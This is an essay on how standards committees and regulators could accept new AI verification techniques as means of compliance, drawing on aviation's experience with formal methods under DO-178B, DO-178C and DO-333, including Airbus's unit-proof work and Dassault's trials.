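# How standards bodies should admit immature AI verification techniques as means of compliance

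## What a means of compliance is and who accepts it

A means of compliance is a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a product meets a legal requirement. Laws on complex products often state only the required result, for example that an airplane's essential electronics must keep working after a lightning strike, or that a high-risk AI system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Committees of companies, officials and engineers write down methods for showing that a product achieves the result. Regulators accept some of these methods, and manufacturers use the accepted ones to get their products approved. This process is routine for methods that an industry has used for decades. It is harder when a committee must decide whether to accept results from a new way of checking AI systems that looks promising but has no track record.

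Committees face this decision now. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts specific test methods in an appendix because they are so diverse and some are immature. NIST asked reviewers whether they could think of a better way to handle them.

Civil aviation had the same problem with formal methods, in which an engineer builds a mathematically defined model of a program and proves properties of the model. The 1992 aviation software standard briefly mentioned formal methods as a possibility, but proper rules for using them came out in December 2011.

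### Who does what

In the US, the government sets the requirements for small airplanes. *Accepted means of compliance*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an applicant to use a means of compliance that the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted. This can be a consensus standard, which is a document agreed by a committee of companies, authorities and experts. The standards organisation ASTM writes most of the consensus standards for small airplanes.

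The FAA then goes through ASTM's text clause by clause. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), in effect since 18 November 2026, accepts many of the standards unchanged. In a guide on electrical loads, the FAA changed every "should" to "must". In the standard on systems and equipment, it rejected dozens of tables showing which airplanes each requirement applies to, and substituted its own wording on lightning. It limited some simplified load calculations to small, slow airplanes. In a footnote, the FAA adds that the whole list is for traditional designs and that novel ones need a fresh evaluation. A regulator can therefore accept a method with different wording, or for a smaller class of products than the committee intended.

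Aviation software works the same way. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly write a standard called DO-178 in the United States and ED-12 in Europe. Version B dates from December 1992 and version C from December 2011. The FAA recognises version C in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Both agencies describe the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". The standard sets numbered objectives, and a developer who chooses it must meet every objective that applies and produce the data to prove it.

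A developer may also propose an alternative method, one that the standard does not describe, but this carries a heavier burden of proof. EASA wants an equivalent level of software safety and approves alternatives one product at a time. The FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) required the applicant to explain the intent of each objective it wanted to meet differently, show that its approach gave the same assurance, and get the FAA's agreement before starting work.

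The EU's AI Act uses the same roles under other names. The European Commission requests standards, and the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them. A company that follows a resulting harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity with the law. It can still show compliance by other means (*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, 2026).

It is still unclear who will write the methods for the most capable AI models. NIST is trying out "zero drafts", which it writes and then submits to a standards organisation that will probably change them. The UK's AI Security Institute offers, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), to work out best practice with developers, as possible material for later standards. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), those three companies have considered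 a self-regulatory body that would set safety standards. A regulator would still have to accept any of these documents before it became a means of compliance, however competent or well placed its drafters were.

### How DO-178 is built

DO-178 follows the steps by which airborne software is developed. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe these steps in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. The developer starts with system requirements, which describe what the whole system (say, the flight controls) has to do, and derives high-level requirements for the software from them. The developer then defines the software architecture and the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. The programmer writes source code, and a compiler and linker turn it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft's computer.

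At every step the developer has to verify the output, both in itself (is it consistent? can anyone check it?) and against the step before. DO-178B recognises three ways of doing this:

- Review is a qualitative judgement by a person who reads the item.
- Analysis is an examination that somebody else could repeat with the same result.
- Test means running the executable code, with normal and abnormal inputs, and comparing what it does with the requirements.

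Reviews and analyses cover everything up to the source code. DO-178B envisaged only testing as a way to check that the executable code meets its requirements, and this was the main obstacle to using proof for that check.

Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, stresses that DO-178B is not a safety standard. Safety requirements come from outside it, as part of the system requirements, and DO-178B covers whether the software implements them correctly. If a system requirement is wrong, software can meet every objective and still be dangerous.

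How much a developer has to show depends on what happens when the system fails. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, DO-178B has 66 objectives, by Joyce's count. Lower levels have fewer, and at the upper levels someone independent must do part of the verification. The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code, as Wiels, in *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, sets out:

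| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition inside each decision, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Each decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | Each statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | No set amount |

Suppose a program retracts the landing gear if the lever is up and the aircraft is off the ground. One test in which the gear retracts is enough to execute the statement. Level B requires another test in which the gear stays down. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the lever condition false, and one with only the airborne condition false. Without all three, the tests might not reveal that a programmer had left out one of the conditions.

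Measuring this is part of coverage analysis, the check that testing was sufficient, which Brown and colleagues call "verification of verification". The developer confirms that test cases exist for every requirement, then looks at which parts of the code those tests exercised. Since the tests come from the requirements and never from the code, unexercised code means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code is there without any requirement calling for it. A technique that replaces tests also removes this check, so its supporters need another way to establish how much checking is enough. The formal methods supplement, DO-333, had to provide one.

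DO-333 is a supplement because the drafting committee decided early on to keep the core objectives independent of any technology, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012). The committee therefore put particular techniques into separate documents, each of which adds, changes or removes objectives when a developer uses that technique. It also meant to revise the standard "without raising the bar", since it thought DO-178B already balanced effort and confidence well.

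### Certification credit, and three uses of a technique

A technique earns certification credit when the authority accepts its result as evidence for an objective, in place of other evidence. Stack usage is one example. A running program keeps the data of its unfinished function calls in a block of memory called the stack, and if the program outgrows that block, it may crash or overwrite other data. A developer can run the program through many scenarios, record the highest usage and add a margin, but the worst combination of calls may never occur in the tests. An analysis tool can instead use the executable code to calculate a limit that no run will exceed. This limit may be higher than the true maximum, but it is never lower if the method is sound and its assumptions hold. If the tool calculates a limit of 6 kilobytes for an 8-kilobyte block, and the authority accepts that result instead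 of the test measurements, the analysis has earned credit.

Brown and colleagues write that formal analysis can replace testing for properties such as stack usage and worst-case execution time. It can also help show that the executable code meets its requirements. If the developer analyses the source code for this purpose, it must also verify that the properties it proved still hold in the executable code. But formal analysis could not replace all testing of the executable code, and Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and the primary means of verifying that code. The developer gets credit for particular objectives, or parts of them, and must provide other evidence for the rest.

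Most uses of a technique involve no credit. A developer may just want to find bugs, and even an unreliable technique can help with that because somebody can check each reported bug by hand. Joyce notes that engineers often build formal models that are deliberately unfaithful to the software, which are useful because they find problems. Wiels reports that companies used model checking (an automatic search through every state a model can reach) on their design models with "No certification credit yet". The companies got a better model earlier in the project.

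A developer may also submit a technique's result along with all the evidence the standard requires. If the result turns out to be wrong, the formal basis of the approval stays the same, because the required evidence is still there. However, a reviewer who has seen an impressive proof may read the test results less carefully.

A technique needs formal admission only when it replaces required evidence. The developer then skips some tests because of the technique, and a flaw in it leaves a gap that no other evidence is sure to fill. According to Joyce, the formal methods supplement likewise applies only if formal analysis replaces some of the testing in the evidence submitted for certification.

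The distinction is less clear for AI. In aviation, according to Joyce, formal methods had to be "at least as good as" the conventional approach, but for some properties of AI systems no conventional approach exists. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) observes that for many AI systems nobody can give a mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety, which leaves tests, statistics and structured arguments. If a new technique supplies the only evidence for a requirement, the approval depends on it at least as much as if it had replaced a test, so a committee should put it through formal admission too.

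### What makes a technique immature

An immature technique works in some cases but lacks settled limits, qualified tools or a record of use for compliance. These are separate problems, and one can be nearly solved when there has been no progress on another.

A method's limits come first, because nobody can tell what a result means without knowing them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a method's credibility should depend on empirical evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limitations. They add that a competent evaluator doesn't make a method valid. Someone can carry out a procedure perfectly and learn nothing about the question asked. The method should also be repeatable. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a basic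 assumption of standardisation is that independent parties can apply a method and get consistent results, and AI evaluation practice is still immature.

A proof technique may be mathematically sound while the program that implements it has bugs, so the tool has to be considered separately. Aviation does this through tool qualification, which is evidence that a developer can trust a software tool for the way its output is used.

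Wiels lists five criteria that Airbus set for using formal methods. One was that normal software engineers could use the method on normal machines. A technique that only its inventors can use is hard to standardise, and a regulator would struggle to find anyone independent to check the results.

The remaining consideration is the record of use. The FAA lets developers keep using older DO-178B processes that include formal methods only if it evaluated and accepted those processes on a previous certified project. This conflicts only slightly with the view of Kalkar and colleagues, who don't think widespread use makes a method credible. A regulator can learn much more about whether a technique can replace a test from one project on which the authority examined the evidence and accepted it than from a hundred companies using the technique to find bugs.

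### Admitting too early and admitting too late

If a committee admits a technique too early, people will rely on results they misinterpret. Kalkar and colleagues warn that unsupported findings can enter the shared evidence base and influence companies and policymakers. The damage is more direct when the technique earns certification credit, because the developer has dropped the test that might have exposed the mistake. Early rules can also hold back a field. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a proposal about research into the inner workings of neural networks, addresses the objection that premature formalisation could restrict methods and discourage exploration.

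The same proposal argues that waiting is risky too, because the field may become too large and varied for anyone to organise later. Aviation offers more concrete evidence of the problems late admission causes. Joyce quotes a complaint from a user of DO-178B: "There is no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project." Each applicant had to build its case from scratch. In its guidance on alternatives, the FAA warned that a proposal made late in a project could delay it, and that foreign authorities might refuse what the FAA had accepted. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem under the AI Act, where late harmonised standards have left companies unsure which measures will satisfy the law and certification bodies without objective criteria.

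Delay can cost safety and not just money. When the FAA opened its small-airplane rules to consensus standards, in the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), one of its reasons was to get safety-enhancing technology into airplanes faster. (This was the agency's expectation when it made the rule, so it isn't a measurement of what slow acceptance had cost.)

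A committee will probably hear far more complaints about admitting a technique too late than about admitting it too early. Companies harmed by late admission know it and complain, as the users of DO-178B did. Early admission produces no complaints until something fails, and possibly not even then, if nobody traces the failure to the technique. The volume of complaints is therefore a poor guide to which error is worse.

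The committee can also decide in stages. Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the criteria that evaluators can already verify from those they cannot yet measure reliably, and adding obligations as methods develop. Under DO-178B, a developer could take a smaller step by proposing formal proof as an alternative method for a single project, with the onus, in Joyce's words, "entirely on the applicant" to convince the authority.

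## Accepting a technique project by project: Airbus and formal proof before 2011

A short section of DO-178B, on "alternative methods", covered the single-project route. The committee had left these methods, which included formal methods, out of the main text because they were too immature in 1992 or had limited use in airborne software. Rushby's (1993) *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, a guide written mainly for FAA certifiers, reprints the section and explains what an applicant could do with it.

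According to Rushby, an earlier draft of DO-178B stated that an analysis could include a formal proof of correctness, which would have made proof an ordinary form of analysis. That sentence is not in the final text.

### How a project-specific agreement works

Under DO-178B, the authority and the applicant first settle which regulations and special conditions apply to the aircraft. The applicant then proposes its means of compliance and describes the software aspects in a plan. The authority raises any problems it sees, and the applicant must get its agreement to the plan. At the end, the authority reviews a summary of the work and the evidence behind it.

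An applicant with an alternative method also has to explain in the plan how the method changes the development process and the data that process produces, and why the system will still meet its safety objectives. The applicant has to support the safety explanation with evidence, including evidence that someone has used the method.

Wiels describes certification as a negotiation that lasts throughout development and starts again for each aircraft. In Europe, the authority and the applicant record what is particular to the aircraft in a certification review item, and the FAA's equivalent is the issue paper. Both documents set out the open question, each side's position, and how the two sides resolved it.

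A company that wants to reuse a proof tool on its next aircraft can cite the precedent, but under DO-178B even the tool's qualification applies only to one system. A competitor may not know which arguments the certification authority accepted.

The authority also needs someone who understands the method. Rushby cites a 1993 US General Accounting Office report that the FAA delegated 90 to 95% of certification work at Boeing and McDonnell Douglas to approved employees of the manufacturers. The FAA delegated the entire approval of the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its own staff did not know the system well enough. An agency in that position would struggle to judge a new kind of proof, and Rushby told certifiers they would have to become expert in whichever method an applicant chose.

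### What Rushby told the FAA

Proof would most obviously save money by replacing unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. Rushby had heard estimates that unit testing took up to 30% of software development costs. To get credit for using proof instead, an applicant would have to show that it was at least as good as unit testing.

For critical aircraft software, an applicant can't show this by counting the dangerous failures that get past each method. The limit engineers use for a system is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and confirming a rate that low by testing would take about a billion hours without a failure, or 114,000 years. DO-178B therefore relies on how carefully the developer worked. Rushby also found very little documented evidence on how well the conventional methods performed on safety-critical software. Without a measured standard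 to beat, an applicant has to identify each purpose the unit tests served and show that something else now serves it.

Rushby thought using formal methods without seeking credit was a good place to start, because it builds the record of use called for in the alternative-methods section. A bolder developer could replace some conventional documents with formal specifications, but would have to show that reviewers could understand them.

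Rushby was doubtful about dropping unit tests. Unit tests run the compiled program, so they can expose compiler mistakes that a proof about the source code can't. Authorities would want considerable evidence before they relaxed the test requirements. Rushby expected formal methods to be used sooner to prove that specific dangerous errors never occur, such as a program reading beyond the end of an array. His report also recommends using formal methods on the hardest parts of a design, such as the software that coordinates redundant computers, because testing is weakest there.

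Airbus did almost the opposite. It went for the unit tests first, and on fairly simple code.

### From a research trial to the A380

Airbus started its work on formal verification in 1996, according to *Deploying formal methods* (Randimbivololona, 2004), a talk on the company's experience. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) reports on the trial of Caveat, a tool from the French atomic energy commission that proves properties of C programs. The tool had to be usable by ordinary engineers, cope with real avionics code and fit into the existing process. Airbus also wanted proof to replace the most tedious and expensive tests rather than be an extra task, so it would eventually need certification credit for proof.

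With Caveat, an engineer states what must be true when a function (a small, self-contained piece of the program) finishes. The tool works backwards through the code to calculate what must be true at the start. For example, if a function adds 5 to x, and x must end up greater than 0, then x must start out greater than −5. Caveat then tries to prove that this starting condition always holds. If it fails, it displays the part it couldn't prove. The failure may be due to a bug in the program or just to the limits of the prover.

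The company's developers, sometimes with help from proof specialists, tried Caveat on three kinds of code:

- A logic function had 32 inputs and 10 outputs, and Caveat proved that at least one output is always on. Even if every input were a simple on/off signal, a tester would face more than four billion combinations.
- Another function decides whether to load files from a floppy disk. The developers identified 20 properties, 19 of which were reasons to refuse (for instance, a file name of 50 characters or more). Caveat proved all 20.
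- The third function interprets data from a hardware register. Caveat couldn't read the values in a constant table, so the developers entered them by hand, but they could then check the function without the hardware.

Randimbivololona and colleagues estimated that proof saved about 20% of the time on the second example, and they expected a similar gain on the many avionics functions that resemble it. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one example and from people who already planned to introduce the tool. Their finding that an ordinary software engineer could do proofs with Caveat after one week of training is more useful to a standards committee. The tool couldn't handle some features of C, but the coding rules for critical avionics software already restricted those features.

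In 2001, Airbus began to transfer Caveat to the teams developing software for the A380, along with two tools that calculate limits on stack usage and execution time. The teams used Caveat from 2002, and by 2003 it was part of the company's normal verification workbench, with training and user support. Randimbivololona describes the A380 use as partial and shows Caveat applied to the self-test subsystem of the flight controls. In *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006) say this use affected only the design phase and the checking of individual units. They call the approach competitive "for a certain category of software".

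Airbus named the new activity "unit proof". Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe how it works:

1. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements for each function as a formal contract. The contract covers what the function may assume about its inputs, what it must deliver, and which data it uses to do so.
2. An engineer writes the function in C.
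3. The tool extracts the flow of data and control from the code, and an engineer compares this with the design.
4. The tool tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract.
5. An engineer analyses the results.

Randimbivololona gives the example of a function that searches a list for an element. Its two-line contract requires the function to return 1 exactly when the element is in the list and 0 exactly when it isn't. A tester would try a few lists, perhaps with the element at the beginning, at the end and missing, whereas a proof covers every list.

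### The argument to the authorities

Suppose the engineer had written only the first line of that contract. Caveat could still prove it, but the function could return 7 or any other number except 1 when the element is missing. A proof covers every case, but only for the properties that somebody wrote down. When Airbus gave up the unit tests, it also gave up the coverage analysis that might have revealed such a gap, so it needed a substitute.

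An important part of Airbus's case for formal proof depended on manual review. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus argued to the authorities that its set of properties was complete, and supported this with formal proof and reviews. Moy and Ledinot describe the checks in more detail. The tool verifies that the contract specifies some behaviour for all possible inputs, and engineers then check by hand that it gives the value of every output under every condition. Comparing data flows shows whether the code uses the data specified in the design. An independent reviewer looks for code that can never run, which the proof would not reveal.

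Airbus's argument also covered the compiler, which Rushby had seen as the main obstacle. Airbus analysed the compiler's output, including the effects of the compiler settings, to make sure that what it had proved about the source code was still true of the executable code. It also kept testing at higher levels, because the high-level requirements were still in ordinary language. These tests checked how the functions worked together, their timing and their use of the hardware.

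Souyris and colleagues mention another reason to keep many of the tests. Manufacturers often develop the computer and its software almost from scratch for a new aircraft, and running the tests on the real hardware also reveals hardware defects. Unit tests aren't run for that reason, so an applicant who looked only at the purposes listed in the standard would miss this benefit. Before accepting a replacement for a test, a committee should therefore ask experienced testers what else the test tends to catch.

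Airbus also had to qualify Caveat. Under DO-178B, it counted as a verification tool, which may miss an error but can't put one into the product. Airbus had to show that the tool gave the expected results on a set of representative cases. This seems a light check for a tool whose results replace tests, and it made confidence in the exhaustive proofs depend partly on a limited number of examples. DO-178B had no specific requirements for proof tools, and the committee later moved tool qualification into a separate document.

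The authorities accepted the argument, although Joyce says it was apparently "not a trivial matter" to persuade them. Their acceptance covered unit proof, but not the proofs Airbus was developing about groups of functions that call each other. Souyris and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the coverage argument for these was still a research topic. Airbus was also still validating a tool to prove the absence of errors such as reading beyond an array. Rushby had expected this kind of proof to come before the replacement of unit tests.

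### Dassault's two trials

Dassault Aviation, another French aircraft maker, had much less success with Caveat, as Ledinot and Pariente (2006) frankly report in *Formal Verification of Hand-Coded Software*. Dassault wanted to prove 350 safety properties of a hand-written program with more than 70,000 lines, which detects and handles sensor faults. The program often used several pointers to the same place in memory, which Caveat could not yet handle efficiently. After significant training, an engineer needed nearly six months to prove four properties of a 3,000-line sample that had no such pointers.

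Dassault then switched to Caduceus, a new tool that could handle them. The program had eleven levels of functions calling other functions, and the proofs worked on the lowest six. Above that, the formulas became too large and too numerous for the automatic provers. At one level the tool generated 4,950 formulas, basically to show that about a hundred similar pieces of data did not overlap in memory. After one and a half person-years, Dassault had not proved even the first five properties for the whole program. Some earlier proofs also stopped working when the tools changed, even though the code and its annotations had not. A certifier would worry about this, since evidence for an approval should be repeatable.

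Airbus and Dassault had both used Caveat, so its success at Airbus depended on the code and on proving one function at a time. A committee that had heard only from Airbus might have set the limits on its use too wide.

Another Dassault trial, which began in 2004, went better. It covered flight-control software for Falcon business jets, automatically generated from a graphical model in units of about 50,000 lines. Dassault wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred assertions about the program's internal values. Most of these assertions required a value to stay within a certain range. The tools proved about 85% of them all by abstract interpretation, which here means calculating the range of values each variable could take, without running the program. They proved the rest by deduction, as Caveat does.

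The setup took an expert about a month. Dassault's engineers had previously spent about a month per release analysing the assertions by hand, so the setup saved roughly a person-month on each release after the first.

In this trial, proof strengthened a manual analysis. Moy and Ledinot introduce it as a replacement for robustness testing, but they later explain that Dassault had never done this check by testing, because it considered such tests costly and inconclusive. Strengthening a manual analysis is easier to get accepted because, according to Souyris and colleagues, when a formal technique replaces a review or analysis, the main difference for certification is that the applicant must qualify the tool. The trial is good evidence that proof can improve on manual analysis of generated code, but little support for dropping tests.

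### How the exceptions became committee work

Few companies followed Airbus. Hayhurst observed in *Mending the Gap* that the avionics industry at large was hesitant, and that few developers had used formal methods for certification credit. The user who complained about the lack of objective criteria did not want the standard to recommend formal methods. Users just needed to know how to deal with them when they came up on a project, according to the complaint, which Joyce reproduces. Case-by-case agreements could not meet this need, however many Airbus obtained. Airbus had a similar concern. Randimbivololona ended the September 2004 talk by asking what certification framework would fit best.

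The joint committee to revise DO-178B, made up of RTCA's SC-205 and EUROCAE's WG-71, first met in March 2005. It planned to finish in 2008, according to Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), but took about three years longer. The committee assigned formal methods to a subgroup, which started from a list of issues that RTCA and EUROCAE had collected. Some were obstacles to credit, such as objectives that specifically required tests. Others concerned complex software that was hard to verify conventionally and for which formal methods might help. Joyce, a member of the subgroup, thinks the likely reasons for setting it up included the Airbus experience, growing discomfort with the limits of testing, and the successful use of formal methods in other industries.

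Joyce lists 25 people who were members of the subgroup at some point between about 2006 and 2009. Duncan Brown of Aero Engine Controls and Kelly Hayhurst of NASA chaired it. The FAA and EASA had one member each. Airbus and the avionics company Rockwell Collins had two each, and Dassault had one. Several tool makers took part, including AdaCore and LDRA, as did researchers from the French aerospace laboratory Onera and the University of York.

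### What the pilots contributed, and the risk in who wrote the rules

The subgroup could have learned from research papers what a proof tool establishes and why the mathematics is sound. The Airbus pilot added an argument that authorities had examined and accepted, including an answer to the difficult question of coverage. It also provided experience of training ordinary engineers and maintaining proofs as software changed. Dassault's failure on hand-written code was equally informative. Ledinot and Pariente remark that experiments on small examples don't provide all the insight needed for industrial-size software, and their own trial supports this.

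The pilot projects clearly influenced the rules. The coverage requirements in the draft that Brown and colleagues describe closely resemble the argument Airbus had used for unit proof. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) notes that DO-333 itself documents the A380 case.

The same people were often involved in both. Hervé Delseny and Jean Souyris of Airbus and Virginie Wiels of Onera co-wrote the 2009 account of Airbus's tools, and all three sat on the subgroup. Delseny and Wiels were also among the four people who presented its draft rules in 2010. Emmanuel Ledinot represented Dassault. Souyris and colleagues wrote that they were working on the evolution of standards "in the hope to facilitate future use of formal techniques".

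One risk is that the committee will tailor the rules to the technique that the pilot projects happened to use. A demand for a complete set of properties suits a company that writes a contract for every small function, but a company that wants to prove a few critical properties of a whole program may still have to do almost all of the conventional testing. Another is that the committee will hear too favourable an account. Moy and Ledinot conclude that formal methods are practical and cost-effective, but employees of Airbus, Dassault and a tool maker helped write their article. Their conclusion is probably right for their own projects, though an outsider would have trouble checking it.

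Keeping such people off the committee would have been a mistake, because few others had taken a proof through certification. The subgroup also included the FAA, EASA and companies with other techniques, which gave it some protection. Ledinot had also published a failure, and a committee should ask for that kind of evidence from every pilot project.

The authorities' own account of a pilot would also help, because it could explain which evidence persuaded them, what they asked for beyond the applicant's offer, and what they would have refused. Joyce's word "apparently" suggests that even a member of the subgroup knew about the A380 negotiations only secondhand. If a regulator wrote such an account after each project-specific agreement, leaving out commercial secrets, a committee drafting rules would depend less on the applicant's version of events.

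## Setting the evidence threshold: the formal methods supplement, DO-333

RTCA published the subgroup's rules on 13 December 2011 as DO-333, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, which also covers air traffic management software. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA study, says an applicant who follows DO-333 can get credit for formal methods without first justifying them as an alternative method.

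The threshold was still "at least as good as" the conventional approach. Since there was hardly any data on how well that approach worked, the subgroup compared proof and testing one purpose at a time. It set conditions on the formal method itself and worked out which of DO-178C's objectives a proof could meet. Where a check made sense only for tests, the subgroup wrote a substitute.

### Three conditions on the method

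An applicant has to show that its formal method is correctly defined and justified. Tudor (2013), who had been a member of the subgroup, lists what this involves in *Standards Relationships*.

- Every notation must have a precise, unambiguous, mathematically defined syntax and semantics.
- The applicant must justify the soundness of each analysis method. A sound method never reports a property as true when it may be false.
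- The applicant must describe and justify every assumption behind each analysis.

Syntax determines which statements are well formed, and semantics determines what they mean. The requirement "the warning light comes on if the pressure is low for two seconds" could mean that the pressure has to stay low for two seconds without a break, or that several short drops adding up to two seconds are enough. In a formal notation, the engineer has to choose one of these meanings, which the tool then analyses.

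Suppose a program divides by a number n. A sound tool calculates that n lies between −5 and 100. Since that range includes 0, the tool warns of a possible division by zero. If n never becomes 0, the warning is a false alarm, which takes an engineer some time to check but doesn't endanger anyone. An unsound tool might check only the first 20 rounds of a loop, find no zero and report the division as safe, although n becomes 0 in round 21. If the developer has dropped the tests because of that report, the error may reach the aircraft.

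Brown and colleagues point out that not all formal methods are sound, and the unsound ones can't earn credit. None of the three conditions limits how many false alarms a tool may raise or how often it may fail to reach an answer. A sound tool can be useless in practice, and the committee left it to the market to determine which tools are useful.

A sound method gives reliable results only if its assumptions hold. Some assumptions concern the aircraft, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver, and others come from the tools. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas et al.) describes a verification process that Airbus was introducing in 2018. Its proof tool could treat a program's floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, although computers round them. Airbus used another tool, Fluctuat, to prove that the rounding errors were small enough to allow this. The proof tool also assumed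 that calculations never produced a number too large to store, which Airbus checked with a third tool, Astrée. Reviewers still had to validate some of the conditions under which functions could be called.

Tudor describes three further objectives in the published supplement. The developer must show that it prepared the formal analyses correctly, that the results are correct and any discrepancies are explained, and that it translated the requirements into the formal notation correctly. Tudor calls the last objective crucial and notes that nothing else in the DO-178 documents corresponds to it.

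### Conservative representation

Most requirements start out as ordinary sentences. An engineer translates them into a formal notation, and the tool proves properties of the translation. DO-333 calls for a review or analysis to show that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the informal one. A representation is conservative if whatever is true of the simplified model is also true of the real thing.

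Joyce illustrates this with a controller that switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. Either x or y can switch the power on, and z switches it off. An engineer wants a simpler model that leaves out y.

The obvious simplification is to delete y and keep everything else. Two conclusions follow from the resulting model:

- After x, the power stays on until the next z. This is true of the real controller.
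- After z, the power stays off until the next x. This is false, because y could switch the power on in between.

The proof of the false conclusion is correct, but only for a controller that has no input y. Someone who trusted the conclusion might start work on a cable that is about to go live.

Joyce contrasts this with another model that also omits y but doesn't imply the false conclusion. Such a model could, for example, let the power come on at any time while it is off, without giving a reason. An engineer can then still prove that the power stays on between x and z, but can no longer prove that it stays off between z and x. In general, an engineer may leave out detail as long as the model still allows everything the real system can do, but some true statements about the real system then become impossible to prove.

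This definition suits a model of the code or design, which is where a proof starts, but it is less suitable when the formal statement is the goal of the proof. For example, the shortened contract for Airbus's list-search function states only when the function must return 1. Everything that follows from this contract also follows from the full requirement, so the contract is a conservative representation if the definition is read literally. But a program that returns 7 for a missing element would satisfy it. When the formal statement is the goal, the reviewer should instead ask whether every program that meets the formal statement would also meet the informal one.

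*The CSL/Tamarack Certification Standard for Critical Software* (2011) avoids this problem by requiring only the model from which the proof starts to be a conservative representation. Joyce's company, Critical Systems Labs, wrote it as a prototype standard for a workshop on theorem proving, and it has no official status.

DO-333 warns that a large gap between the informal and the formal statement may be difficult to review. Joyce goes further and writes that it isn't entirely clear what would be an acceptable way to show that a formal model represents an informal document conservatively. Better tools will not remove this difficulty, because an ordinary sentence has no mathematical meaning that a tool could compare with the formal statement. A person has to judge whether the two match. The formalisation objective at least ensures that somebody makes this judgement explicitly and records it.

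### Which objectives a proof can meet

The substitution was fairly easy for requirements, architecture and source code. DO-178B already allowed analysis at these levels, and formal analysis is a kind of analysis, so the subgroup could leave the objectives unchanged. The table follows Brown and colleagues' 2010 account of the draft.

| Objective | How formal analysis can help to meet it |
|---|---|
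| Compliance | It can prove that the output of a development step satisfies the input. A reviewer must still check that any requirement added along the way is correct and has a reason to exist. |
| Accuracy | A formal notation is precise and unambiguous. |
| Consistency | It can check formal statements for contradictions. |
| Compatibility with the target computer | It can find conflicts with a formal description of the computer. |
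| Verifiability | If an engineer can express a requirement in the planned notation, this is evidence that somebody can verify it. |
| Conformance to standards | A syntax checker can find badly formed statements. Reviewers check the rules that a tool can't. |
| Traceability | It can prove that the output fully satisfies the input, and that each part of the output is necessary for this. |
| Algorithms | It can check the behaviour of an algorithm that someone has modelled formally. |

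The developer has to deal with contradictions before doing any other analysis. Suppose one requirement is that a valve must be open above 4 bar, and another is that it must be closed above 5 bar. At 6 bar, the valve would have to be both open and closed. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a tool that assumed both requirements could "prove" any claim about the aircraft, including false ones.

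Traceability has to work in both directions. A program may well satisfy every requirement and still do something none of them calls for, such as erasing the maintenance log. The developer therefore also has to show that every part of the program is needed to meet some requirement.

For some requirements, proof is better than testing. Moy and Ledinot give the example of a program that must never enter a certain error state. A tester can run the program a million times without seeing that state and still not know whether the next run will reach it. Brown and colleagues make the same point about requirements with "always" or "never", which a finite set of tests cannot in general verify.

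The executable code was the difficult part. DO-333 lets a developer use formal analysis in place of some tests of whether the code meets its requirements, for both normal and abnormal inputs. The developer must then show by other means that the verification was thorough, and that properties proved of the source code also hold for the compiled program.

### Four activities in place of structural coverage

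Structural coverage (how much of the code the tests have run) has no meaning for a proof, which doesn't run the code at all and takes every possible path into account. DO-333 contains four activities that serve the purposes of coverage analysis instead:

- Complete coverage of each requirement. A proof covers a requirement for all inputs if its assumptions hold, so the developer verifies every assumption.
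- Completeness of the set of requirements. The developer shows that the requirements give an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output.
- Detection of unintended data flow. The developer checks that each output depends only on the data it is supposed to depend on.
- Detection of extraneous code. The developer looks for code that doesn't trace to any requirement, including code that can never run.

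Unusually, DO-333 specifies "review or analysis (other than formal)" for finding extraneous code. Moy and Ledinot explain that this is because no algorithm can decide for every program whether a given line will ever run. A tool that caught every unreachable line would raise too many false alarms to be usable, so a practical tool has to miss some. It could then wrongly report that there were none, which makes it unsound. Such a tool may still help a reviewer, but the applicant can't claim formal credit for it.

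### The memory-transfer status function

The appendix to Brahmi and colleagues' paper contains a real function small enough to check by hand. Avionics computers have hardware that copies blocks of data without occupying the main processor, and the function tells the rest of the software whether such a transfer has finished. It checks two bits in a hardware status register. The busy bit is 1 while a transfer is in progress, and the error bit is 1 if the hardware has detected a programming error.

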